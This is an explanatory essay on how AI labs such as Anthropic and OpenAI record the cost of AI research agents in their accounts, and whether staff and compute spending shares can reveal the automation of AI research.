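# How AI labs' accounts record the work of AI research agents, and whether spending shares can reveal automation

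## What an AI lab spends on research

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train large AI models and sell access to them, spend their research budgets mostly on people and the computing power ("compute") those people use. For most of the field's history, researchers planned the tests and wrote the code, and chips ran it. AI research agents now do some of the researchers' work. These are AI systems that carry out multi-step research or engineering tasks, such as writing code or running experiments, with limited human direction. Labs pay for agents' work by paying for chips, as they do for any other computing.

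Suppose a researcher has to write a program to test a new training method, which would take her a week. She gives the job to an agent and spends the week directing it, checking its code and planning the next test. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic's engineers increasingly work like this. Say the agent reads 40 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and writes 5 million. An outside customer would pay $350 for that at the prices in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which are $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written for the flagship model. The lab does not charge itself list price, but it pays for the chips, so its compute bill rises. Its payroll doesn't change, because the researcher's salary is the same.

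A lab's compute bill can rise while its payroll stays the same for different reasons. An AI agent might take over a week of a researcher's work, or a team that uses no agents might run its next trial at twice the size. An outsider who sees only the totals for staff and compute cannot tell whether any work was automated.

### Where the compute goes

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. Their spending on compute is therefore mostly rent, which covers four kinds of use.

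An AI lab uses some of its compute to serve customers, running finished models to answer outside users' requests. Engineers call running a trained model "inference". Compute also goes to final training runs, which produce the models that the lab releases. Experiment compute is what the lab spends on trial training runs, tests and other research runs, including training models that it never releases. Internal inference is running a trained model for the lab's own purposes.

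Only some internal inference replaces human effort. Labs also use models to generate synthetic data, which is text for training other models, in quantities that staff would never write themselves. Agent inference is the part of internal inference that does work staff would otherwise do. It extends beyond research. OpenAI reports growing use of AI assistance by its sales, marketing and finance teams as well as its researchers. An agent can generate both kinds of research cost in a single task, such as when it writes a training script (agent inference) and then launches the run (experiment compute).

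In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a finer breakdown, with compute reported under seven headings: three stages of training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. They expect that labs already track compute closely for planning and cost control, and think the main difficulty is sorting jobs into categories. Some jobs are hard to classify. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores, so much of what is usually called "training" consists of inference.

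### Staff cost and the staff share

Staff cost covers salaries, benefits and stock-based compensation, which is pay in shares or options. Accountants record stock-based compensation as an expense although no cash leaves the company, so a staff figure that omits it is too low. Published comparisons sometimes omit it. Anthropic did so when it compared the value of its internal model use with its personnel expenses.

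The staff share is then a simple fraction:

staff share = spending on employees ÷ total research and development spending

Chan and colleagues propose a counterpart to the staff share called the capital share, which is compute costs for research and development as a percentage of all research and development spending. The two shares do not quite add up to 100 percent, since labs also buy data, office space and much else. When compute costs grow faster than all other costs, the capital share rises and the staff share falls.

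The numerator requires some judgement. For their headcount measure, Chan and colleagues would exclude people who build products on top of existing models, along with marketing, business and legal staff. Outsiders rarely have figures broken down this way. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) want the same quantity for an economic model of AI progress in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but complain that public data give total employees rather than researchers.

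*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by Cottier and colleagues, estimated the cost of research staff, hardware and energy for both experiments and training runs. Cunningham and colleagues take from it a figure of around one third for researchers' salaries. That is a share of the cost of developing particular models, and the share of a whole lab's research budget may differ. The figure also predates the widespread use of agents. Still, it suggests that staff were a large expense only a few years ago, so their share had plenty of room to fall.

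### Final training runs are the smaller part

Evidence indicates that AI labs spend less than half of their research compute budgets on training the models that the public sees. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
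|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

None of the three published these percentages. Each is a ratio whose denominator is better known than its numerator. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors in September 2024. These listed $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, which was that year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch guessed that "multiple" meant two, which makes $2 billion of research compute and, with training compute added, $5 billion in all. If OpenAI had spread the cost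 over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs would be about 8 percent of it, so the guess matters little to the conclusion. The reported figures were also partly forecasts, because the documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024.

Epoch had to reconstruct the top number, the cost of the final runs, model by model. The usual method starts with the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Dividing that by the number of operations a chip performs in an hour, at the fraction of peak speed it reaches in practice, gives chip-hours, and multiplying by the hourly rent gives dollars. For the type of chip that Denain and Wu assume, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations at a quarter of peak speed takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, or some $2.2 million at $2 an hour. For GPT‑4.5, the largest OpenAI model of the period, Epoch had better evidence about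 the machines than about the operations, so it estimated the cost directly from a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives $400 million or somewhat more, which is most of the half billion dollars that Epoch assigns to OpenAI's final runs.

These estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's percentage depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent, though that is an underestimate because they could not also remove Hailuo's experiments from the total. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only fees to outside compute providers and leaves out its own machines, so its true share is probably lower than 12.3 percent. Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for how efficiently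 chips run during reinforcement learning, and the lower range, in the appendix, would raise the estimated cost of final runs above what the range in the body of the article implies. I would not draw any conclusion from the gap between 12 and 23 percent. But for final runs to make up a majority, the estimate for OpenAI would have to be too low by a factor of five, and nothing in the method seems capable of producing an error that large.

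For the other 77 to 90 percent, Denain and Wu list experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models, but they cannot divide the money among them. Epoch could not separate OpenAI's "training" from its "research", because nobody outside the company knows how it distinguishes the two. If agents did any of the labs' coding in those years, their cost is probably also in that 77 to 90 percent.

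Coding agents were probably a small cost in 2024, at least for OpenAI. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. No share can exceed 100 percent, so it was at most 1 percent around the beginning of 2026, and coding agents are unlikely to have taken much more than that in 2024. OpenAI did not give the current share in the announcement, and a hundredfold rise could have brought it to half a percent or to 50 percent. The company cautions that such figures do not on their own measure research progress.

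Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute at about $9 billion for 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026. Anthropic's recent accounts also show more compute going to research and internal use than to customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch could not break down about $4.5 billion of one company's 2024 spending, and agents account for an unknown part of the equivalent amount today. Cunningham and colleagues enter "No data available" for the inference share of research spending.

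### Why anyone watches the staff share

Economists have a long-standing reason to care how a producer divides its spending. Consider a lab that wants a given amount of research as cheaply as possible. It will move money between researchers and chips until an extra dollar buys the same amount of extra research either way, since otherwise it could do better by moving some more. Each input's price is then proportional to what one more unit of it contributes. Add the assumption that doubling every input doubles research effort, and a convenient result follows, which Cunningham and colleagues use throughout their model:

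share of spending on an input = percentage rise in research effort from 1 percent more of that input

If staff take 30 percent of the budget, 1 percent more researchers should yield 0.3 percent more research effort. This calculation treats a share of spending as a measure of how strongly research effort responds to an input. In the same model, the boost that research gets from more capable AI is proportional to the share of spending that goes on inference for research, which is why the lack of a figure for that share concerns Cunningham and colleagues so much.

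The result depends on labs choosing their inputs well, and there is reason to doubt that they do so every year. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before using it, so this year's mix of people and chips partly reflects last year's guesses. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the shares would still reveal what a lab *believes* each input to be worth. That seems right, but a lab's belief about the value of agents is weaker evidence than their actual contribution. How the shares change when chips get cheaper relative to people also depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

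Other people watch because progress could speed up sharply if AI systems come to do most AI research, and this could happen inside a few companies before anyone outside noticed. Chan and colleagues worry that safety research and human review might not keep pace. Capability tests, the most common public evidence, measure what a model can do on a set problem, not how much of a lab's work it does. Headcount is also unreliable. While agents still need people to direct them, each researcher may become more valuable, so a lab that is automating quickly might keep hiring. Spending is more practical to track because companies already record it for budgets and taxes. Chan and colleagues rate their capital share as highly feasible to collect and only moderately sensitive to disclose, and they suggest that governments gather it in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Like most of their measures,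 it would lag behind events, since a lab records the cost of automation only after the automation has happened.

They also name its main defect, which is that a rising capital share could come from automation, larger investments in training, changes in the price of compute, or waste. Better records might remove the complications of price changes and waste. The serious difficulty is telling whether a growing lab is automating research or doing what I will call scaling of experiments. Under automation, research tasks pass from people to AI agents, and agent inference grows because agents are doing what staff used to do. Under scaling of experiments, people keep all their tasks and the lab gives them more compute to experiment with.

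If a lab spends $1 billion on research staff, $2 billion on research compute and nothing else, its staff share is one third. If it spends the same on staff the next year but $4 billion on compute, the share falls to 20 percent. The share falls by the same amount whether the extra $2 billion paid for agents that now write and debug most of the lab's code, or for trial runs several times larger than the previous year's, which the same people designed and coded in the same way as before.

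## How an agent's work reaches the accounts

Accountants record the cost of the researcher's week of programming differently depending on whether she or an agent does it. Suppose she does it herself. Her salary is $300,000 a year, and when she joined, the lab granted her shares worth $2 million that become hers over four years. Accountants value the shares on the day of the grant and spread that value over the four years she must stay to earn them, which adds $500,000 a year to the cost of her salary. A week of her time therefore costs about $16,000 if she works 50 weeks a year. The lab reports all of it as research and development expense, because US companies record an employee's pay, including shares, under the function she works in.

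Some costs, however, are recorded later than the work they pay for. Private companies often grant shares that employees receive only if the company lists on a stock exchange or is bought. Accountants record no cost for those shares until that happens, and then record several years' worth at once, so a lab's staff costs can jump in the quarter it goes public. Companies also sometimes treat the cost of writing software as an asset and charge it to later years. According to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*, a finance newsletter's commentary on the company's share-sale filing, software companies do this with only a small part of their development costs, and that part ends up in cost of revenue (the cost of serving customers).

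### From tokens to chips

If an agent writes the program, the lab first records the work as a count of tokens, here the 40 million the agent reads and the 5 million it writes. Processing them takes chip time. Suppose each chip reads 2,000 tokens a second and writes 100, although real speeds vary greatly with the model and with how many requests the chips handle together. Reading then takes 20,000 seconds and writing 50,000, a total of about 19 chip-hours, or $39 at $2 per chip-hour.

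The lab pays for capacity, often under contracts it signed long before the researcher thought of her test, so it gets no bill for $39. Some are cloud contracts with a regular fee. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

Other contracts give the lab control of particular machines for a fixed period, which US accounting rules treat as leases. Under an operating lease, the lab records an even cost each year, much like rent. Under a finance lease, it accounts for the machines as if it had borrowed money to buy them, writing down their value over the term and recording interest separately. That interest normally falls outside research expense, so the same chip doing the same work for an agent can add less to research expense under a finance lease.

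Anthropic uses several of these arrangements. Hindustan Times reports that some of its chips belong to companies that exist to borrow money, buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. Anthropic has also signed very large leases that have not begun and do not yet add to its expenses. Its first confidential draft for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sorted its obligations into real estate leases, infrastructure equipment leases and purchase commitments. The public version replaces the two lease classes with operating leases and finance leases, according to National Law Review's comparison of the drafts. The new classes give more information about the accounting treatment of each lease, but they no longer separate equipment from buildings.

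### Anthropic's cost lines

The fullest public example of what happens next is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that companies must file with the SEC before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October. On 2 November it filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which extended the results to the end of September. Both documents are preliminary, and the company can still change them.

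Tom's Hardware describes three main costs in the filing. Cost of revenue covers inference for paying customers. Research and development covers compute for training and for research into new models, plus any internal use of Claude, Anthropic's model. Sales and marketing consists largely of fees to the cloud companies and other partners that resell Claude. All three include compute costs. The researcher's agent is an internal user, so its 19 chip-hours belong in research and development, the same line as her salary. That line also includes every experiment and every final training run, since OnlyCFO confirms that Anthropic records model development there.

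Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost between training, research and serving, according to Tom's Hardware. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports from the amended filing that the company assigns capacity to wherever it will be most productive. A chip might serve customers in the afternoon and run the researcher's agent at night. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the research portion by subtraction. Tom's Hardware subtracted the cost of paying customers and a generous allowance for free users from the total, which gave only a minimum.

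Because the lab has already paid for most of its capacity, an agent's job may not change this quarter's total. Its effect on the accounts depends on what the chips would otherwise have done. They are unlikely to have been idle, since Anthropic says its customers want more compute than it can supply. If the 19 chip-hours would have served customers, some cost moves from cost of revenue to research. If they would have gone to an experiment, the cost stays in research and no published figure changes, even though an agent has done a researcher's work. The total rises only when the lab buys more capacity to make room for agents.

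When Anthropic runs short of compute, it can buy more at short notice. It bought $5.0 billion of compute this way in the third quarter of 2026, and says that such compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). When activities share a pool of compute, somebody has to decide which of them bears the extra cost.

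A hypothetical lab uses 100 million chip-hours in a quarter. It buys 90 million under long contracts at $2 each and the other 10 million at short notice at $5 each, for a total of $230 million. Research uses 60 million chip-hours and customers use 40 million. The lab's only other research cost is $60 million for research staff.

| How the lab charges the short-notice chips | Research compute | Customer compute | Staff share of research spending |
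|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone, at the average price | $138 million | $92 million | 30.3% |
| To customers | $120 million | $110 million | 33.3% |
| To research | $150 million | $80 million | 28.6% |

A lab could defend any of these methods. Assigning the cost to serving customers makes sense if a surge in their demand forced the purchase, while an average seems fairer if the chips are interchangeable. The choice of method can change the staff share by almost five percentage points, although the same people and agents did the same work. That is small next to the fall that large-scale automation could cause, but large enough to distort a comparison between two labs, or between two years if a lab changes its method.

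Counting all internal use as research also puts some costs in the wrong category. According to Rai, Anthropic's sales and operations teams use Claude, as do its engineers. A salesperson's salary belongs in sales and marketing. If the cost of an agent that takes over some of her work goes into research and development, automating sales work will lower the staff share of research spending even if research itself hasn't changed. How much this matters depends on how much internal use comes from outside the research teams.

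The lab has more detailed information than its published accounts contain. Anthropic has calculated the monthly value of its internal use at the prices it charges customers. To do this, it almost certainly counted the tokens, so it should have a record of internal inference separate from experiments and training. The published accounts don't show this separation because accountants convert internal inference into a share of the pool and add that share to all other research and development spending.

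### What the US rules require

ASC 730, part of the accounting rules that the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes for US companies, defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that might lead to a new product or process, or to a significant improvement in an existing one. Development means turning such knowledge into a plan or design, and it includes building and testing prototypes. Routine changes to existing products and fixing faults in commercial production count as neither. Testing a new training method is therefore research, but repairing the service for paying customers is not, whether an agent or an engineer does the work.

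ASC 730 lists the costs that a company should include:

- materials, equipment and facilities
- personnel
- intangible assets, such as patents, that the company buys from others
- services that others perform under contract
- a reasonable allocation of indirect costs

The researcher's pay is a personnel cost. An agent's work comes under equipment if the lab owns or leases the chips, and is closer to a contract service if the lab pays a cloud provider. The FASB wrote the core of this rule in 1974, when it could safely assume that equipment would not do researchers' work. The company also has a good deal of freedom in dividing a shared pool, because the rule requires only that the division be "reasonable". However, general and administrative costs count only if they clearly relate to research, so a sales team's use of Claude would seem not to count.

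In most cases companies must record these costs as expenses immediately, without carrying them forward as an asset, and must disclose the total for each period. ASC 730 does not require them to disclose the amount for each item on the list, so a lab can comply without revealing how much of its research budget it spends on people.

A newer FASB rule, ASU 2024-03, will change that for companies whose shares trade publicly in the US. It requires a table in the notes to the accounts that splits each relevant line of the income statement into employee compensation (including stock-based compensation), depreciation, amortization of intangible assets and purchases of inventory, with a further category for oil and gas producers. The company must describe in words whatever remains.

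The FASB issued the rule in November 2024. It applies to annual reports for financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, and to quarterly reports in financial years that begin after 15 December 2027. A company that uses the calendar year, as Anthropic does, must publish its first annual table in its 2027 report, which will appear in early 2028, and its first quarterly table for the first quarter of 2028. Companies may adopt the rule early, but Anthropic did not have to follow it in its 2026 filings.

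For the invented lab above, using average prices, the table would show $60 million of employee compensation within $198 million of research expense, a staff share of 30 percent. That share would cover the whole research and development line, which may include engineers who build ordinary products, but outsiders would no longer have to rely on leaks and guesswork to estimate it. The other $138 million, if it consists of cloud fees, would be part of the remainder. The rule has no category for compute, let alone inference, so outsiders will be able to see the staff share fall but won't have the figure they need to explain why.

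### Owned chips, outside models and larger groups

A lab that buys its chips records them as an asset and spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them. Under ASC 730, if equipment has no use beyond a single research project, the company must instead charge its whole cost to research immediately. This exception rarely applies to AI chips, because a lab can move them from running experiments to serving customers. If a chip costs $30,000 and the lab expects it to last five years, depreciation is $6,000 a year. If the lab decides that such chips last only four years, depreciation rises to $7,500. The recorded cost of using the chip for research is then 25 percent higher, even though the agents have done no more work.

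Owning data centres also affects the staff figures. An owner employs technicians to maintain them and may charge part of their pay to research, while a lab that rents pays for this labour through its cloud fee. Of two labs with identical research teams, the one that owns its data centres can therefore report a higher staff share. Under ASU 2024-03, the owner will also disclose more, because the depreciation of its chips will appear within research expense. That depreciation figure will also cover other equipment, and it will not separate the chips' use for experiments from their use for agents' work.

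The record is clearer when a lab uses another company's model. Suppose the researcher gives her task to a rival's coding agent. The rival invoices her lab, usually by the token, and the lab can identify the supplier and the amount in its books. Because the lab has bought a service, it does not need to divide a pool. The rival counts the cost of the same tokens as part of the cost of serving customers, even though they were used for research.

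Some of Anthropic's customers use its models for their own AI research. According to OnlyCFO, Anthropic attributes 5 to 7 percent of its revenue this year to companies that use its products in breach of its policies. OnlyCFO takes these to be mainly companies training their own models on Claude's output. Anthropic records their spending as revenue and the cost of the chips that serve them as cost of revenue. Counting inference only on a lab's own chips would therefore miss any research inference it buys from another lab, and the seller's figures for customer inference include some of its competitors' research.

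An agent's cost is harder to trace when the lab is part of a larger group. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, owns two large computing sites called Colossus and Colossus II. In a share-sale filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX describes training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting capacity at both sites to Anthropic. Anthropic records a cloud fee for an agent it runs there, and SpaceX records revenue. If Grok's developers run the agent instead, there is no fee, and its cost appears as depreciation and electricity in SpaceX's accounts, which also cover its rocket business.

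When a lab belongs to a larger group, outsiders cannot find its total research spending, or the share that goes to staff, unless the group reports its AI business separately. The parent may charge the lab an internal price for its chips, but these charges cancel out when accountants combine the group's results, and they may differ from what an outside customer would pay.

### Which inference counts as labour

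To separate agent inference from its other uses of compute, a lab has to ask whether staff would otherwise have done each job. Some of the uses that Anthropic lists in its amended filing are hard to sort this way. According to Rai, Claude runs experiments, generates and processes training data, automates evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code.

Coding agents are the easiest case. Programmers used to write and review the lab's code, so the tokens an agent uses on those jobs are agent inference. That includes failed attempts, just as a programmer's salary covers the code she throws away. If a lab sets ten agents on the same fault and keeps the best repair, it should count the tokens of all ten, because it paid for all ten attempts to get that repair, even though it would never assign ten programmers to one fault.

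In the third quarter of 2026, the daily volume of code per Anthropic engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Anthropic would not have hired 45 times as many programmers to produce it, so a strict count of the work that staff would otherwise have done would exclude most of that code.

It seems better to ask whether the lab would have given a person this *kind* of job, at the size it gave the agent. Companies already treat wages this way. If programmers became cheaper and a company hired more of them, it would count all their wages as labour, including wages for work it would not have ordered at the old price. The drawback of this test is that agent inference can grow faster than tasks pass from people to agents. A rise in it means that agents are doing more work of a kind that people do, and some of that work may be new.

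Synthetic data mostly doesn't count as work that staff might have done, since no lab would ask its staff to write a billion words of practice problems. A person could write any one of those problems, so the answer depends on what counts as one job. No definition is perfect, but a workable one is a piece of work whose result somebody uses or checks as a whole. A program is one job under this definition, because the researcher reads and runs it as a unit. The practice problems are not separate jobs, since nobody reads them one by one. If the researcher asks the model for 50 examples and checks each of them, that work counts because she might have done it herself.

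Automated grading counts as agent inference only when it does work that staff would otherwise do. Before a release, for example, staff might read several hundred of a model's answers to dangerous questions and judge whether it should have refused. If another model does this instead, its tokens are agent inference. During training, a model may also grade millions of answers so that the system can learn from the scores. Those tokens are not agent inference, because no lab would assign that grading to employees.

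Labs have, however, paid outside contractors to compare smaller numbers of answers. A model that replaces these contractors replaces human labour, but their fees were never counted in the staff share. Including the model's cost in the combined labour share (spending on employees plus agent inference, as a fraction of research spending) would therefore make labour appear to grow when the model had only replaced contractors. A lab that wanted to include this work would also have to add contractors' fees to its earlier figures.

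The attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning do not count as an agent's work, though they are the easiest to mistake for it. A model in training may receive a broken program, read the files, edit them and run the tests. A coding agent repairing the lab's own software does the same things, and may use the same model and chips. The lab uses the agent's repair, but it uses the score from the training attempt to adjust the model and usually discards the program. Staff could not have made the training attempts instead, because the lab needs the model's own attempts to train it.

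To measure agent inference, a lab needs to record why it had its models generate tokens internally, not just how many they generated. The same tokens can serve two purposes, as when a lab saves its engineers' sessions with a coding agent and later trains a model on them. Generating those tokens still counts as agent inference because they were generated for engineering work, and only the later processing counts as training.

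All these uses can fall within research and development under ASC 730, so sorting them doesn't change the published total. A lab would have to sort them from its own logs, and an auditor of the ordinary accounts would have no particular reason to check the result.

### When an agent launches a training run

Suppose the researcher's agent finishes the program and then uses it in a 24-hour trial training run on 256 chips. The agent starts the run, checks on its progress and writes a summary. The run takes 6,144 chip-hours and costs about $12,300 at $2 an hour. If the 19 chip-hours of the earlier example cover everything the agent reads and writes, the agent's own work still costs $39.

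The $39 is labour and the $12,300 is an experiment. If the researcher had started the run, nobody would have added the cost of the chips to her wages, and the agent should be treated the same way. Any inference inside the run is also part of the experiment, including the millions of attempts that a model in training may make at its tasks if the trial uses reinforcement learning. But if the agent asks another model to help it interpret the results, those tokens are agent inference, because the researcher would otherwise have done that work.

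In this case, a lab that labelled everything the agent started as agent inference would overstate agent inference by a factor of more than 300. Labelling the whole job as an experiment would barely change the experiment total, but it would leave the agent's labour out of the accounts. To avoid both mistakes, the lab can take the agent's tokens from the system that serves its models and the cost of the run from the system that assigns chips to training jobs. The run is an experiment no matter who starts it, even if the agent does so under the researcher's name.

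Waiting also costs the lab less when an agent does the work. The researcher draws her salary throughout the 24-hour run, whether or not she has anything else to do, while an agent uses tokens only when it checks on the run. Part of the staff cost the lab used to record was payment for waiting, and the lab records no equivalent cost when an agent takes over.

Suppose setting up a trial used to take the researcher a day, so she ran five a week. With agents doing the setup, she runs 50. Weekly spending on trial runs rises from about $61,000 to $614,000, while the agents' own work, at $39 a trial, adds less than $2,000. Even if the lab sorted every dollar correctly, its accounts would show more than 99 percent of the additional spending going to experiments, although it could run the extra trials only because agents had taken over the researcher's setup work.

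## What an agent's work is worth in dollars

In the earlier example, the lab paid $39 for the chip time an agent used to write the researcher's program. An outside customer would have paid $350 for the same tokens, and a week of the researcher's time costs about $16,000. If chips are scarce, the lab may also have lost a sale by using them itself. The largest of these amounts is about 400 times the smallest, and people who discuss AI research agents quote all of them, often without saying which one they mean.

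### Four valuations of one program

Of these valuations, only the lab's cost enters its accounts as spending on the agent, so the staff share and the combined labour share should be calculated from it. That cost should include the chips that the lab uses to supervise its agents. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that OpenAI estimates monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. Including it would raise the cost from $39 to about $47.

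List price is convenient to publish because a lab can multiply its internal tokens by the prices on its website without revealing what it pays for chips. No one paid the resulting amount, but it shows what an outside company would pay for the same use and roughly how heavily the lab uses its own models.

The revenue forgone matters to a manager deciding whether to run the agent or sell the chip time. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, so each dollar of serving cost brought in almost $7. At that rate, selling the $39 of chip time would have brought in about $270.

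If a person would otherwise have done the job, that person's wage shows how much the lab saved on staff. The saving depends on whom the agent replaces. The researcher's week costs $16,000 with her shares and $6,000 without them, and an intern's would cost less. OpenAI's Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT‑5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, which suggests that the intern's wage is often the right comparison. Time that people spend directing the agent and checking its work reduces the saving. If the researcher needs a day to check the program, the lab saves four days of her time, or about $12,800 counting her shares.

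Pricing an agent's work at human wages overstates its value when the lab ordered the work only because agents made it cheap. If a lab pays $39 for an agent to write a program but would never have paid a person $16,000 to write it, the program is worth somewhere between those amounts to the lab.

| Valuation | The researcher's program | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's cost | $39, or $47 with monitoring | How much did the lab spend on the agent? |
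| List price | $350 | What would an outside company pay for the same use? |
| Customer revenue forgone | about $270 | Should the lab run the agent or sell the chip time? |
| Wage of the person replaced | $6,000 to $16,000, less supervision | How much did the lab save on staff? |

### Anthropic's payroll comparison

Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November 2026 compares the value of the company's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, with its monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock-based compensation. According to Rai, the value of internal use first exceeded those expenses in April 2026. The value of internal use grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

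The April comparison sets the list price of Claude's work against the cost of employing people, so it does not show that Anthropic was spending more on Claude's work than on people. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, allows a rough conversion from price to cost. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's gross margin was 85 percent in the first half of 2026. At that margin, a dollar of use at list price cost the company about 15 cents, and use with a list price equal to its payroll cost about 15 percent of that payroll.

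Anthropic's personnel expenses were $1.7 billion in the third quarter, or $106,920 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). About $1.1 billion of that was stock-based compensation, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Without stock, personnel expenses were about $200 million a month. Internal use worth $200 million at list prices would have cost Anthropic around $30 million, which is about 5 percent of the $570 million monthly payroll including stock. The amounts for April were probably somewhat different, since these are third-quarter figures.

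The 15 percent could be too high, because the margin compares Anthropic's costs with what customers paid, and many pay less than list price. Willison (2026) reports that subscribers who pay $100 to $500 a month now receive credits of equal value to spend at list prices, on top of their ordinary access. On the other hand, chips became more expensive after June. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third, and that Anthropic attributed its lower margin mainly to compute bought at short notice.

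A larger problem is that Anthropic counted all internal use of Claude, including use outside the research teams and bulk jobs that staff would never have done. In April, internal use came to roughly $1,800 per employee per working day, assuming pay per head was the same as in the third quarter. Agent inference for research must have cost less than internal use as a whole, though nobody outside the company can say how much less.

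Internal use rose 250-fold in eight months, which is almost exactly a doubling every month. If growth was steady, use in September was worth about 32 times as much as in April, or about $6.5 billion a month at list prices. At 15 cents per dollar of list price, that would have cost nearly $1 billion, about 30 percent of Anthropic's monthly compute bill and well above its payroll even with shares included. On the same assumptions, the cost of internal use passed the payroll without shares in July, about three months after the list-price value did.

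Growth was probably not steady, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Willison reproduces an Anthropic chart of the code changes its staff and agents merge each day. The number rose from about 1,000 on weekdays in January to about 3,000 in late May and a peak of just over 30,000 in September. If internal use followed the same path, more of its growth came after April, and September's cost was higher still.

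The chart also shows that output need not rise as fast as use. Merged changes grew about 30-fold while the value of internal use grew 250-fold, so Anthropic used about eight times as much Claude, at list prices, for each change it merged. Some of the extra use may have gone to harder problems or to work that doesn't produce code, and some to repeated attempts and reviews that added little.

### When chips are scarce

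A good reply to the 15 percent figure is that Anthropic says customers want more compute than it can supply, so it could have sold every chip-hour that its staff and agents used. Internal use worth one payroll at list prices would then have cost Anthropic close to one payroll in lost sales, and the company's comparison would be fairer than it looks.

This argument works best for small amounts of use. If the September estimate is right, Anthropic's internal use was worth more at list prices than the roughly $5.7 billion a month that customers paid it in the third quarter. To sell all that capacity, Anthropic would have had to double its sales within weeks, presumably by cutting prices. Cloud companies would also have taken a fee on whatever it sold through them.

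A lab can sometimes replace the chips as well. If it can rent more at short notice for $5 an hour, the researcher's agent costs it at most $97, because the lab could rent another 19 chip-hours and still make the sale. The lost sale is the true cost only when the lab can't rent more chips at a price that customers would cover.

The chips might also have been used to run an experiment instead of to serve a customer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how security restrictions limited work on its Astra model in August. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the compute used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in a week, and about 85 percent of the lost compute went to other models. OpenAI reports that its researchers found other uses for the compute, so at least in the short run the alternative to one research use was mostly another research use.

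If a lab divided its chips perfectly, the last chip-hour would be worth the same in every use, and the price customers pay would also measure the value of an experiment. In practice, teams have fixed allocations and customers' demand changes by the hour, so the two values can differ. Counting lost sales, internal use probably cost Anthropic between 15 and 100 percent of the list price, and closer to 100 percent when demand was highest.

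Accountants record what the lab paid for the chips, not any revenue it gave up by using them for research. If the researcher's agent displaced a customer, accountants would still charge $39 to research, and the lab's total revenue would be about $270 lower than it could have been.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day, valued at the API prices that outside developers pay. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000. The median was $14 in late March, according to the investor Tunguz, who read the figure from OpenAI's chart.

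At list prices, the median researcher's use was worth $600 a day, which comes to $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. Use at the 90th percentile was worth $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. Visa filings from 2025 show OpenAI paying 29 technical employees salaries of $200,000 to $530,000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*. The median figure is below the lowest of those salaries, and the 90th-percentile figure is more than three times the highest.

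These figures are based on API prices, which, as Mink points out, do not show what OpenAI pays to run the work. Fortune (2026) treated them as costs when it reported that the median researcher was "burning" more than $600 a day "in computing costs". If OpenAI's margin were the same as Anthropic's, the annual cost would be about $22,500 for the median researcher and $260,000 at the 90th percentile.

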